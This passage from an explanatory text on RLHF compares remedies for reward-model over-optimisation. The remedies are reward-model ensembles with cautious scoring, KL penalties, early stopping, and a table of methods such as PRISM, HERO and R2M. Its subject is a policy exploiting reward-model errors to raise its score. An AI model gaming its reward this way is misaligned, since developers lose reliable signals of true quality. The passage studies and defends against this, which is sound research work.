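An ensemble combines several reward models so that a flaw in one of them has less effect. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They compared the average of the five scores with two more cautious rewards, the lowest score and the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

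mean − λ · variance.

Suppose four reward models score 380 at about 1.5 and the fifth, which detects the error, scores it 0.5. All five score 370 between 0.9 and 1.1. The average is still higher for 380 (1.3 against 1.0), but the lowest score is higher for 370 (0.9 against 0.5). The effect of the disagreement penalty depends on λ. At λ = 0.5, it lowers the reward for 380 only to about 1.2, still above the reward for 370. If all five reward models miss the error, none of the three rewards will correct it.

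The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Both cautious rewards prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples. With 25% of the training labels reversed, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

Under PPO, the cautious rewards alone reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without visibly lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy improved much less.

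Later findings give reasons for caution about using ensembles on near-correct answers. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between reward-model disagreement and true quality among a policy's ordinary answers. Viswanathan and colleagues tested a substitute for an ensemble that needs only one reward model. They averaged four dropout scores from that model, which did not improve on the raw scores in their benchmark. Reward models trained on the same comparisons also share the mistakes in those labels. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random in their experiments, whereas annotators who skip the subtraction all err in the same direction.

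A KL penalty limits every change to the policy, good or bad, and does not correct the reward model's wrong rankings. In the example where the answer 380 scores 0.2 points higher, even the best choice of penalty results in lower accuracy than giving both answers the same score. A penalty is therefore most useful when developers do not know what the reward model gets wrong.

Early stopping has a similar effect. But developers need regular checks against an answer key, human raters or a judge that isn't used in training to know when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, stopping at the peak would have preserved the gain from training with the weaker judge, but training with the stronger judge produced a larger gain.

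### Comparing the remedies

The training results come from different policies and tasks, so the methods can't be ranked by their gains. None of the experiments measured how often the policy gave near-correct answers before and after the change to reward or training. The choice of method depends mainly on which error a developer has found and whether a reliable checker exists.

| Remedy | Error addressed | Tested in reinforcement learning? | Main cost |
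|---|---|---|---|
| CPMI labels | Plausible wrong steps score too high | No, best-of-n only | Needs correct answers; labelling is cheaper than usual |
| PRISM | Plausible wrong steps score too high | Yes, one small policy | Rejects more correct steps |
| Grouped scores | Equally good answers get different scores | Yes, one policy and four reward models | 15% slower training; some right and wrong answers tie |
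| HERO | Wrong answers outscore right ones; verifier gives no signal | Yes, two policies | Reference answers and two scorers |
| Sentence-level rewards | One false sentence in a good answer | Yes, one policy | Detailed human labels and a large scorer |
| R2M | Reward model falls behind the policy | Yes, three policies | Small extra computation; trains on its own rankings |
| Ensemble with a small KL penalty | Errors that only some reward models make | Yes, one small policy | Training and running five reward models |
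| KL penalty or early stopping alone | Any error that grows with optimisation | Yes | Less improvement, or regular quality checks |
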